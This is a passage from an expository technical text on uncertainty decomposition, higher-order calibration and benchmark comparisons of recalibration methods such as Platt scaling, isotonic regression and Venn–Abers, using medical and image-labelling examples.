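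One of the criteria Sale and colleagues list for such measures is that shifting a distribution without changing its spread should leave the epistemic part the same. Mutual information does not meet this criterion. If *p* is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the epistemic part is 0.029 bits, but if *p* is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, it is 0.108 bits, nearly four times as much. This may not be a flaw, since a doctor may well care more about the difference between no risk and a 20% risk than between 40% and 60%. Sale and colleagues offer an alternative that does meet the criterion, based on how far the distribution would have to move to put all its weight on one probability.

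Credal sets need different formulas. One option is to take the highest entropy in the set as the total uncertainty and the lowest as the aleatoric part. For A these are 0.83 and 0.08 bits, which makes 90% of the uncertainty epistemic, compared with 7% under the decomposition for distributions. The evidence about A is the same in both cases, so a statement that "most of the uncertainty is epistemic" means little without the formula used to calculate it. Hofman and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to split uncertainty for credal sets.

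### Why single outcomes cannot reveal the spread

All these formulas take the second-order distribution as given. Checking whether it is correct requires the right kind of data. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast to explain the difficulty.

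Suppose that the model gives 50% to 100 scans. In an ambiguous batch, every scan is a true borderline case with a probability of 50%. In a mixed batch, half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. If each scan comes with one doctor's label, about 50 labels are positive in either batch, in no pattern that the model can detect. With labels from two doctors who judge independently, the batches look completely different (1 means "needs a cast"):

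| | Ambiguous batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| One label per scan: positive | about 50 | about 50 |
| Two labels per scan: 00 | about 25 | about 50 |
| 01 | about 25 | 0 |
| 10 | about 25 | 0 |
| 11 | about 25 | about 50 |
| Variance of the true probability | 0 | 0.25 |

The variance follows from the pairs. If a scan has a true probability *p*, both labels are positive with probability p², so the share of 11 pairs estimates E[p²]. Subtracting the square of the average gives

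Var(p) = E[p²] − (E[p])²,

which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous batch and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the mixed one. The aleatoric part, E[p(1−p)], is half the rate at which the doctors disagree. Ahdritz and colleagues call a set of *k* independent labels for the same case a *k*-snapshot.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to defer to a doctor, because a doctor would get every case in the mixed batch right but would do no better than the model on the ambiguous batch.

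### Why no scoring rule rewards the right spread

Ordinary probability models learn from single outcomes by minimising a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved that this method doesn't work for training models to output second-order distributions.

Let L(R, y) be any penalty for reporting the second-order distribution R when the outcome is *y*. If the true second-order distribution has the average *m*, the outcome is 1 with probability *m*, and the expected penalty is

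(1−m) × L(R, 0) + m × L(R, 1).

The true distribution affects the expected penalty only through *m*. For both A and B, the expected penalty of any report R is 0.9 × L(R, 0) + 0.1 × L(R, 1). Any report that is best for A is therefore also best for B, so no choice of L can make the true report the single best one for both.

The published theorem goes further and states that, for two broad classes of penalty, the true report isn't even among the best. This is too strong for one class, the continuous penalties that are lower exactly when the report gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. The Brier score of the report's average belongs to this class, and under it the true report ties for best with every other report that has the same average, so training still doesn't favor reports with the right spread.

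The problem affects evidential networks, which output a second-order distribution directly. A natural penalty for them is the Brier score averaged over the reported distribution, which equals (average − y)² + Var(R). The model can always lower this penalty by reporting no spread. Designers therefore add a second penalty for departing from a flat distribution, so the reported spread depends on that penalty's weight. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) had already found that the penalties then in use don't encourage faithful reports.

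Bengs and colleagues conclude in their 2023 article that learning a second-order distribution seems to require a Bayesian prior, a distribution chosen before seeing the data. The choice matters most when evidence is scarce. Starting from a flat prior, 2 outcomes among 20 patients give an average risk of 13.6%, compared with the observed rate of 10%. If the treatment threshold were 12%, the prior alone would determine whether a patient like A gets treatment. With 200 outcomes among 2,000 patients, the same prior gives an average of 10.04%.

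### Higher-order calibration

With snapshots, we can check the spread. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Such a model would have to report "0% or 100%, equally likely" for the mixed batch and exactly 50% for the ambiguous batch.

When the reported distribution of probabilities is identical to the true distribution among the cases that share a report, the two kinds of uncertainty have a definite meaning. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty among those cases, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty equals the actual variation in their true probabilities. This follows directly, because anything calculated from one distribution also holds for an identical one. The proof needs no assumption about how the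 data arise.

As with ordinary calibration, an uninformative model can be higher-order calibrated. An example is a model that gives every scan the same distribution, copied from the whole population. Its epistemic uncertainty includes all the variation between scans.

"Epistemic" here refers to differences between cases that the model lumps together, which don't disappear with training on more examples. In the earlier example, a blood marker split the patients with a 10% risk into one in five at 42% and the rest at 2%. If the patients' records include the marker but the model doesn't use it, the right second-order report has a variance of 0.0256, which describes how much risk varies within the group. B's Beta(200,1800) distribution is also legitimate, but its variance is 0.000045 because it describes only how precisely 2,000 patients determine the group's average.

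The simplest way to achieve higher-order calibration uses an existing model and a calibration set in which each case has *k* labels. The method groups cases by the model's prediction, calculates the fraction of positive labels for each case, and uses the fractions in each group as that group's second-order distribution. With two labels per case, the fractions can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so they only roughly approximate the true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and enough cases, the mismatch between this distribution and the distribution of true probabilities averages at most about 35 percentage points with two labels per case and 5 with 100.

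Two labels per case are still enough to estimate the average and the variance, as in the X-ray example, and therefore to split the variance into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. For each group of cases with the same prediction, about 1,000 pairs of labels guarantee with 95% confidence that the collected fractions are within 5 percentage points, on average, of what unlimited pairs would give. Knowing only the variance leads to wide intervals. If the standard deviation of the true probabilities is 10 points, an interval guaranteed to contain 95% of them must extend about 45 points on each side of the average.

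Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and deer. At least 50 people had labelled each photograph. They trained an ordinary network on separate images with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and the other half for testing. They treated the share of people who chose each label as that label's true probability. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the snapshots included more labels, and using more than two labels clearly helped.

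The photographs with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People recognised them easily, so a better model could too. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or otherwise ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. One exception was a photograph of a cat in someone's arms, which looks unmistakable but had divided the labellers. The network gave almost every photograph a different prediction, so the researchers sorted them into 100 bins by the most likely object and its probability, and the results are averages over these fairly broad groups.

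### Correcting a reported spread

Many models already report a mean *m* and a variance σ² for each case, for instance from the disagreement among several networks. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, ask how to measure the error in these reports and how to correct it. For each possible report, let η₁ be the share of cases whose first label is positive and η₂ the share whose two labels are both positive. The reports are right if η₁ = m and η₂ = m² + σ², so the second-order calibration error is the average of

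|η₁ − m| + |η₂ − (m² + σ²)|.

Estimating η₁ and η₂ is hard when almost every case has a different report. As with ordinary calibration error, the worst-case estimation error may not shrink at all as data accumulate without an added restriction. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to *m* and σ², which blurs neighbouring reports together. η₁ and η₂ then have to change smoothly, so polynomials can approximate them closely.

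With *n* pairs of labels, the estimation error is then at most a constant times (log n)^1.5/√n, and no method can do better in the worst case than a constant times 1/√n. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many pairs, which is the usual rate for estimating an average. At 10,000 pairs, the logarithmic factor multiplies the bound by about 28, though it may be an artefact of the proof. Bins fixed in advance give the 1/√n rate without the logarithm, and Ciosek and colleagues don't claim to beat them.

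The same estimates yield a correction called second-order Platt scaling, named after Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate ordinary probabilities. It replaces *m* with η₁ and σ² with η₂ − η₁². For example, suppose a model outputs an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 for a group of scans, of which 60% have a positive first label (η₁) and 50% have two positive labels (η₂). The corrected average is 0.6 and the corrected variance is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, almost three times the original.

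The guarantee covers only the noisy version of the model, so a hospital would have to use that version. Identical cases would then get different figures, the same drawback as with the randomised forecasts described earlier. However, earlier work by some of the same researchers found that noise of a realistic size hardly affects how well a model ranks cases.

### A test that a wrong spread can pass

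*Can we trust our models?* proposes a different standard under the name "epistemic calibration", which needs only one label per case. Let *q* be the frequency of the outcome among all cases that receive the same second-order distribution, and let φ be a probability drawn at random from that distribution. The model is epistemically calibrated if

E[(q − φ)²] = Var(φ).

The article presents this as a check that the reported epistemic uncertainty matches the real error of the individual predictions. But expanding the left side gives

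E[(q − φ)²] = Var(φ) + (q − mean of φ)².

The variance appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only the condition that *q* equals the mean, so the test does not measure the spread. For the mixed batch of X-rays, a model that reports "exactly 50%" passes, although the true variance is 0.25. For the ambiguous batch, a model that reports "0% or 100%, equally likely" also passes, although the true variance is 0. This is expected given Bengs and colleagues' result, since single labels contain no information about the spread beyond the mean.

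Epistemic calibration is a useful, stricter test of the mean than ordinary calibration, because it checks each kind of report separately. Suppose a model gives an average of 10% to two groups of equal size, with a narrow distribution for one and a wide distribution for the other. If the outcome occurs in 7% of the narrow group and 13% of the wide group, the model passes an ordinary calibration check, because the overall frequency is 10%, but it fails epistemic calibration. A doctor could then learn something about a patient's risk from the width of the distribution, which the model should have included in the average. The article also defines an error measure which, with enough data and fine enough bins, becomes the average of (q − mean of φ)². A gap of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to this measure, so a small value can still reflect a large gap.

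### Errors that all the models share

In practice, most second-order distributions come from refitting a model or training several versions of it and measuring how much the predictions vary. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such estimates are "fundamentally incomplete", because the models' predictions can be similar and still be wrong.

Let *p* be a patient's true risk and *f* the prediction of a randomly chosen refit. Then

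E[(f − p)²] = (E[f] − p)² + Var(f).

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which all the refits share, and the second is the variance among them. If the true risk is 20% and the refits average 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0001. The variance is only about 1% of the squared error, so someone who looked only at the refits would conclude that the 10% estimate was very well supported.

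Bias is hard to avoid. A simple model may be unable to represent the true pattern. A large neural network can represent almost anything, but developers usually constrain its training to keep it from fitting noise, and this weakens the real patterns it learns as well.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the effect on simulated data in which the quantity to be predicted swings rapidly up and down over part of the input range, with almost no random noise there. They trained a deep ensemble, a set of networks fitted to the same data from different random starting settings. All the networks smoothed over the swings in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where its errors were largest. The ensemble counted those errors as noise, which inflated the aleatoric estimate. A user would have wrongly concluded that more data couldn't help.

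The ensemble also missed part of the variation. All its networks were trained on one dataset, so their disagreement reflected the random starts but not the chance selection of cases in the dataset. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained networks from ten random starts on each. The ensemble's spread was too small by comparison. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data, is meant to capture the missing variation, but its estimates were also too low in their experiments.

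They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and looking for bias separately, on held-out data. The lower bound is a rule of thumb, not a theorem, since a Bayesian model with a very wide prior can produce too much spread. An ordinary calibration check on held-out outcomes will reveal bias that affects everyone with the same prediction. Errors that cancel out among those people show up only if someone checks the right subgroup, or if snapshots reveal the variation directly.

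### Outcomes that happen once

Snapshots are often unavailable in medicine, because an outcome such as a heart attack can be observed only once per patient. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that this limit is inherent in the task, because without repeated labels no method can tell a mixed batch from an ambiguous one.

Two different patients with identical records can stand in for a snapshot, because their outcomes have the same probability given the recorded measurements. Such pairs are plentiful only when a model uses a few coarse predictors. Otherwise, researchers have to assume that similar patients have similar risks.

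Several doctors can label the same medical image, but their labels are opinions. They work for predicting what doctors will say but can be misleading for predicting whether a bone will heal. If every doctor overlooks the same hairline fracture, their labels agree perfectly, and a model calibrated to those labels will assign zero probability to a fracture.

The doctors also have to label the scans independently. Suppose that, in the ambiguous batch, the second doctor copies the first doctor's label half the time. The share of 11 pairs rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the estimated variance rises from 0 to 0.125. Half of the uncertainty would then look epistemic, as though a better model could remove it, although all of it comes from scans that nobody can read with confidence.

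## Benchmark experiments on recalibration methods

Data with one outcome per patient can't be used to estimate the spread of true risks behind a prediction, but they are enough to correct the prediction itself. Recalibration does this after training, without changing the model. The developer runs the model on a calibration set of labelled cases held back from training, fits a map from the model's probabilities to the observed frequencies, and then applies the map to every later prediction.

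Researchers usually judge recalibrated predictions by two proper scoring rules, the Brier score and log-loss. For each prediction, log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for what happened. If a patient has the outcome, the loss is 0.11 for a predicted risk of 90%, 2.3 for 10%, and infinite for 0%, so one confident mistake can outweigh thousands of good predictions.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

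John Platt published Platt scaling in 1999 to get probabilities from support vector machines. It fits a logistic regression to the model's output. If the model already produces probabilities, the developer first converts each prediction *p* to its log-odds L, also known as the logit. The recalibrated probability is

1/(1 + e^−(α + βL)),

where α and β are the values that give the lowest log-loss on the calibration set. Clinical statisticians use the same regression to check for weak calibration, and here it becomes a correction. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, for example, a prediction of 90% becomes 74%, 50% becomes 38% and 10% becomes 12%.

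Platt scaling fits only two numbers, α and β, so it needs little data, and it keeps the ranking of patients the same as long as β is positive. Its drawback is that the shape of the correction is rigid. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain that Platt scaling is derived from the assumption that the scores of patients with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of equal width, which real scores often don't. If a model is right about low risks but exaggerates high ones, no α and β can lower the high predictions without changing the low ones.

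The method's results also depend on how it is implemented. The version in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, uses *p* in the formula in place of L. As a result, no values of α and β leave the predictions unchanged, and the method distorts even a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model's predictions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the best fit changes a prediction of 1% to about 7%.

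Temperature scaling drops α and divides the logit by a single number T, the temperature:

1/(1 + e^(−L/T)).

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.5, which lowers the probability from 95% to 82%. The method is popular for neural networks that choose among many classes, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class is most likely.

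With yes-or-no outcomes, temperature scaling moves every prediction towards 50% if the temperature is above 1, and away from 50% if it is below 1. Suppose a model predicts 30% where the real frequency is 20%, and 70% where it is 60%. The first prediction has to move away from 50% and the second towards it, so no single temperature can correct both. Temperature scaling therefore suits a model that is too confident or not confident enough, but not one that overestimates everybody's risk.

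### Beta calibration

Beta calibration gives the two ends of the scale separate slopes:

log-odds of the outcome = a ln(p) − b ln(1−p) + c.

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is Platt scaling on the logit, and if *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the predictions stay the same. The formula follows from assuming that the predictions for patients with the outcome have one Beta distribution and the predictions for the rest have another. The software doesn't allow *a* or *b* to be negative, so recalibration never reverses the order of two predictions.

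The correction to low predictions depends mostly on *a*, and the correction to high ones mostly on *b*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, a prediction of 99% falls to 91% while a prediction of 1% stays at 1%. Platt scaling could not make this correction. But a curve with three parameters is still simple, so a model that is too high at 20%, too low at 40%, too high at 60% and too low at 80% will stay miscalibrated somewhere.

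### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk. Among all maps *m* that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest sum of (Y − m(p))² over the calibration set. The software finds it by sorting the cases by prediction and averaging neighbours whose outcomes are in the wrong order. Five cases are enough to show the procedure:

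| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pooling cases 2 and 3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| After adding case 4 to the pool | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

Case 2 had the outcome and case 3 did not, so the observed frequency drops from 100% to 0% as the prediction rises. Pooling the two cases gives each 50%. That is still higher than the 0% of case 4, so the procedure adds case 4 to the pool, which gives all three 33%. The frequencies no longer fall as the prediction rises, so the procedure stops.

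Isotonic regression can follow almost any pattern of miscalibration when it has thousands of cases, but it overfits when it has few. The 0% in the table is based on one patient, yet every future patient with a prediction of 5% or less would get a risk of exactly 0%. If just one of them has the outcome, the log-loss is infinite, although software often caps it at a very large value. Pooling also gives patients with predictions of 15% and 30% the same risk, so a doctor can no longer tell which of them had the higher original prediction.

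### Venn–Abers prediction

Vovk and Petej introduced Venn–Abers prediction in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) because isotonic regression sometimes made calibration worse. Their method fits isotonic regression twice for every new patient, adding the patient to the calibration set each time. The first fit treats the patient as if they did not have the outcome, and the patient's fitted value is p₀. The second treats the patient as if they did, and the fitted value is p₁.

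Suppose a new patient with a prediction of 3% joins the five cases in the table. If the patient is labelled 0, they extend the run of zeros at the bottom, so p₀ is 0%. If the label is 1, the patient is out of order with case 1, and pooling continues until it includes the first five of the six cases. Two of those five have the outcome, so p₁ is 40%. The gap between 0% and 40% shows how imprecise an estimate from only five calibration cases can be.

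Doctors usually want one number. The standard way to merge the two values is

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

For p₀ = 0.08 and p₁ = 0.14, this gives 0.14/1.06 = 0.132. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) describes the merged value, *p*, as minimising regret in log-loss. If the outcome happens, using *p* instead of p₁ adds ln(p₁/p) to the log-loss. If it doesn't, using *p* instead of p₀ adds ln((1−p₀)/(1−p)). The merged value makes these two increases equal, at 0.058 each in the example. It is a little closer to 0.5 than the midpoint of 0.11, and it can never be exactly 0 or 1. The patient with the 3% prediction would get 29%, where isotonic regression would have given 0%.

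*Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd, 2023) applied Venn-Abers calibration to a random forest that predicts machine failures. The resulting intervals varied in width. The forest gave one machine a probability of 92%, which became an interval from 97% to 100%, and another a probability of 46%, which became an interval from 41% to 70%.

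### What the Venn–Abers guarantee covers

Write p_Y for whichever of the two values matches what happens to the patient: p₁ if the outcome occurs and p₀ if it doesn't. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that

P(Y = 1 | p_Y) = p_Y.

The value that matches the true label is calibrated. The proof assumes that the new patient and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all drawn independently from one population. This holds because isotonic regression is always calibrated on the data used to fit it, since each step equals the observed frequency among its cases. When the guessed label is the true one, the new patient is just another case in that data.

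Nobody can tell in advance which of the two values is the calibrated one, since that depends on the outcome. Many descriptions nevertheless make a stronger claim. Manokhin and Grønhaug, for instance, write that the interval from p₀ to p₁ is guaranteed to contain the true probability. This is false if the "true probability" is the patient's own risk. For example, a model might predict 10% for everyone in a population where half the patients have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk. With 1,000 calibration cases, of which 100 have the outcome, p₀ is 9.99% and p₁ is 10.09%, so no patient's risk lies in the interval.

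The theorem also does not make the interval an ordinary confidence interval for the frequency among patients with the same prediction. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) examined whether the interval could serve as one and found no proof that it could. The article says a valid interval would have to be wider than the gap between the two values.

*Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the interval's width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the interval widens when isotonic regression overfits and narrows as the calibration set grows. This is reasonable if the uncertainty is about the recalibration map. In the example, however, the interval is a tenth of a percentage point wide, and every patient's risk is 8 points away from it. More calibration cases would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to any patient's risk.

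### Which models were miscalibrated

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave too few predictions near 0% and 100%, while naive Bayes, which treats features as independent evidence, gave too many. Neural networks and bagged trees were well calibrated without recalibration. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression when calibration data were scarce, but isotonic regression matched or outperformed it when they were plentiful.

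In 2017, Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that neural networks were no longer well calibrated. The networks had become far larger and more accurate, but also overconfident. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, corrected this surprisingly well.

Johansson and colleagues show that miscalibration can be concentrated in the rare predictions that matter most. Of their 10,000 machine records, 339 were failures. The random forest's expected calibration error was only 0.007 overall, but 0.147 among the cases where it predicted a failure. The forest was underconfident in those cases, as one would expect from an average over many trees, which reaches 100% only if every tree agrees. In their failure predictions, a single decision tree was overconfident, with an error of 0.086, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, was slightly overconfident,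 with an error of 0.036.

Venn–Abers reduced the forest's error in failure predictions to 0.026, isotonic regression to 0.024 and Platt scaling to 0.044. Recalibration made little difference for XGBoost. For a disease that affects 3% of patients, the many healthy people with low predictions would likewise dominate the average error.

### A comparison across 21 classifiers

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested whether recalibration is worth doing on tabular data, using 21 classifiers and 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The datasets came from TabArena, a curated collection of datasets with 500 to 250,000 cases each, from areas such as finance, healthcare and marketing. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression to CatBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and TabICL, a neural network pretrained on other tables.

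The experiments compared Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn–Abers and Pearsonify, a software package that puts an interval around each probability and then reduces the interval to one number. They used five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. For the recalibrated versions, they took a calibration set out of the training data.

On average, Venn–Abers lowered log-loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised it slightly, and Pearsonify raised it markedly. The ranking differs on the Brier score, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake. Isotonic regression lowered that score by 3.7%, close to 4.1% for Venn–Abers and 3.9% for beta calibration. This fits a known weakness of isotonic regression, in which a few predictions of exactly 0% or 100% can greatly increase log-loss even if the calibration map is good everywhere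 else.

Recalibration was less reliable than the averages suggest. Platt scaling lowered log-loss in only 49.8% of runs, so its good average must come from large improvements in some of them. Many of those improvements probably came from weak models. For example, k-nearest neighbours, one of the 21 models, bases each probability on a few similar cases and sometimes assigns 0% to an event that then happens, an error that almost any smoothing would fix.

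Beta calibration helped most often, in 67.1% of runs, followed by Venn–Abers in 63.2%. However, Venn–Abers caused fewer severe failures and slightly more very large improvements. It also increased the processor time needed for predictions by 140% on average, because every new case requires two fits.

The strongest models gained little from recalibration or got worse. TabICL had the best average rank for log-loss, 2.5 out of 21, and CatBoost came second with 3.8. Both ranked ahead of their own recalibrated versions, as did the explainable boosting machine, another strong tree-based model. TabPFN, a pretrained network like TabICL, was an exception and ranked higher with beta calibration than without. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so small differences between methods, such as the half-point between Venn–Abers and beta calibration, should carry little weight.

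### The cost of holding data back

Manokhin and Grønhaug point out a confound in their design. They trained the uncalibrated CatBoost on all the training data, but the recalibrated one only on what remained after they removed the calibration set. If the recalibrated model does worse, either the recalibration map or the smaller training set could be the cause. Similarly, Johansson and colleagues found that their random forest's AUC fell from 0.966 to between 0.957 and 0.962 after recalibration, which they attribute to the smaller training set.

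The design still shows whether a developer with a fixed amount of data should set some of it aside for recalibration. For CatBoost and TabICL, the answer was usually no. But the design doesn't show whether recalibration harms a model that is already trained, such as one a hospital has bought.

*CalArena* is better suited to that second question. Berta and colleagues collected predictions from models that others had already trained, fitted each recalibration map to the predictions on validation data, and compared each model's test scores with and without the map. Their benchmark has 1,159 experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, each pairing one model with one dataset. The table gives the average reduction in the Brier score.

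| | Established models on tables (832 experiments) | Newer models on tables (314) | Image networks (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.034 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.028 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.030 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |

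The image networks gained about ten times as much as the models for tabular data, in line with what Guo and colleagues found about neural networks. The gains on tabular data are so small that the 95% confidence interval of every average in the table includes zero.

Berta and colleagues also counted how often each method outperformed the others, including "no recalibration" as a method. Among the newer models, which include TabICL, beta calibration outperformed more than 70% of the other methods on average, and no recalibration outperformed fewer than half. So when the training data stay the same, a smooth correction usually helps strong models a little. This suggests that at least part of the harm to TabICL in the earlier benchmark came from the smaller training set.

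The effect of recalibration on CatBoost is less clear, because Berta and colleagues pool its results with those of seven other established models. Across that group, the best methods beat only about 60% of their rivals, and not recalibrating beat about half.

Platt scaling did far better on log-odds than on probabilities (last row of the table), which may explain Manokhin and Grønhaug's poor result for it. They define recalibration as a map from probabilities to probabilities, so their version probably used the probabilities directly. If it did, their result reflects that choice more than the method itself.

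*CalArena* also confirms that calibration error alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. For the established models, sorting predictions into ten bins of equal count and replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin reduced the binned ECE more than any other method. It also raised the Brier score the most, by 0.0044, because all cases in a bin get the same prediction.

Developers can recalibrate a model without giving up training data. If they already hold back cases to choose the model's settings, they can fit the recalibration map to the same cases, as in *CalArena*. They can also use each part of the training data in turn as the calibration set for a model trained on the rest. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced a version of Venn–Abers that does this. The Venn–Abers guarantee covers only the version with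 a single calibration set, although the rotating version also appeared well calibrated in experiments.

### Recalibration and conformal prediction for sepsis patients

Majlatow, Shakil and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring in Healthcare*, tested recalibration on the recorded sequences of tests, treatments and transfers for 995 sepsis patients at a Dutch hospital between 2013 and 2015. The task was to predict admission to intensive care, which happened to about 10% of patients. The researchers drew 200 resampled training sets, trained CatBoost on each, and split the patients left out of each into a calibration set of 171 and a test set.

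| Recalibration | Log-loss | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.041 | 0.851 |
| Platt scaling | 0.198 | 0.033 | 0.851 |
| Beta calibration | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.851 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.419 | 0.032 | 0.835 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE but twice the log-loss of the uncorrected model. A calibration set of 171 contains only about 17 intensive care admissions, so isotonic regression can easily assign a risk of exactly 0% to a wide range of low predictions. Some of those patients later went to intensive care, and log-loss penalizes such errors heavily. Majlatow and colleagues also report a poor result for Venn–Abers, but their formula ranks scores instead of fitting isotonic regression twice, so the result may not apply to the standard method.

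They then combined recalibration with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The set should contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, here 95%. The method works in three steps:

1. For each patient in the calibration set, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
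2. Sort the scores and take a high one as the threshold. With 171 patients and a target of 95%, it is the 164th smallest.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. For a patient with a 10% risk, "no intensive care" scores 0.1 and "intensive care" scores 0.9, so the set contains only "no intensive care". For a patient with a 45% risk, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both outcomes. A hospital could refer such cases to a doctor.

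The 95% guarantee holds for any model, calibrated or not, if new patients are exchangeable with the calibration set and the rule that produces the probabilities was fixed before anyone looked at that set. Majlatow and colleagues used the same 171 patients to fit the recalibration map and set the threshold, so the formal guarantee does not apply to their recalibrated models. The prediction sets from every method still contained the true outcome for about 96% of test patients.

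This 96% is an average over all patients, and the sets were much less reliable for those who went to intensive care. Without recalibration, the sets missed the true outcome for 3.85% of patients, and about 96% of those patients went to intensive care, or roughly 37 in every 1,000 patients overall. Only about 100 in 1,000 went to intensive care, so the sets wrongly ruled it out for more than a third of them.

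Majlatow and colleagues favour isotonic regression for reducing this problem, because the share of misses that were intensive care patients fell to 91%. By the same arithmetic, however, the sets missed about 38 intensive care patients per 1,000, no fewer than before. The share fell only because the sets missed more of the other patients. Isotonic regression did improve results among intensive care patients whose set contained a single outcome, which was correct for 55% of them, compared with 49% without recalibration.

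The predictors include the total time from registration to discharge, which doctors don't yet know when they decide about intensive care. The AUC of 0.851 may therefore be higher than they could expect in practice.

### Test cases from the same population

All these experiments draw the calibration cases and the test cases from the same population. Manokhin and Grønhaug deliberately left out changes over time or between places, and TabArena's curators had excluded datasets in which such changes matter. Majlatow and colleagues calibrated and tested on patients from the same hospital and the same 18 months. The results show how well each method learns a correction from a limited sample, but not whether the correction holds in a different population.

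Suppose a hospital perfectly recalibrates a model for a disease that affects 10% of its patients. A second hospital, where the disease affects 20% of patients, then adopts the model. If measurements are distributed the same way among sick patients in both hospitals, and likewise among healthy patients, the odds of disease for any given set of measurements are 2.25 times as high in the second hospital. A prediction of 10% should be 20% there, and a prediction of 30% should be 49%.

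Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression would all carry over the first hospital's frequencies. The benchmarks don't show which would have the smallest errors at the second hospital, because a method's rank depends on how closely it fits cases like those it has already seen. The guarantees of Venn–Abers and conformal prediction would also fail, since the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The width of a Venn–Abers interval depends only on the calibration cases and the patient's score, so a patient at the second hospital would get the same narrow interval around 10% as a patient with the same score at the first.

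## Benchmark experiments on models that report second-order uncertainty

Unlike Venn–Abers, some methods try to show how well the training data support each prediction, so that a patient who resembles none in the training data gets a wider range of probabilities than a typical patient. Most do this by comparing the predictions of many plausible models.

### Bayesian posteriors and the Laplace approximation

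A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution over its weights and updates it with the training data:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(weights) × p(data | weights).

Repeatedly drawing a model's weights from their posterior distribution, and running the model each time, gives a range of predictions for one patient. Neural networks can have millions of weights, which makes the exact posterior impractical to compute, so developers approximate it.

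The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained weights. The curve is wide for weights that could change a lot without making the fit much worse, because the data hardly constrain them. For a single weight and a flat prior, the curve's variance is 1 divided by the second derivative of the total log-loss.

Patient A has 20 comparable cases, 2 of them with the outcome. If the model's only weight is the log-odds of the outcome, the best value is −2.2, the second derivative there is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the standard deviation is 1/√1.8 = 0.75. Converted back to probabilities, the middle 95% of the curve runs from 2.5% to 32%, whereas the exact range was about 1% to 26%. For patient B, with 2,000 cases, the approximation gives 8.8% to 11.4%, which is almost exactly right. The approximation is least accurate when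 data are scarce, which is also when the uncertainty matters most.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

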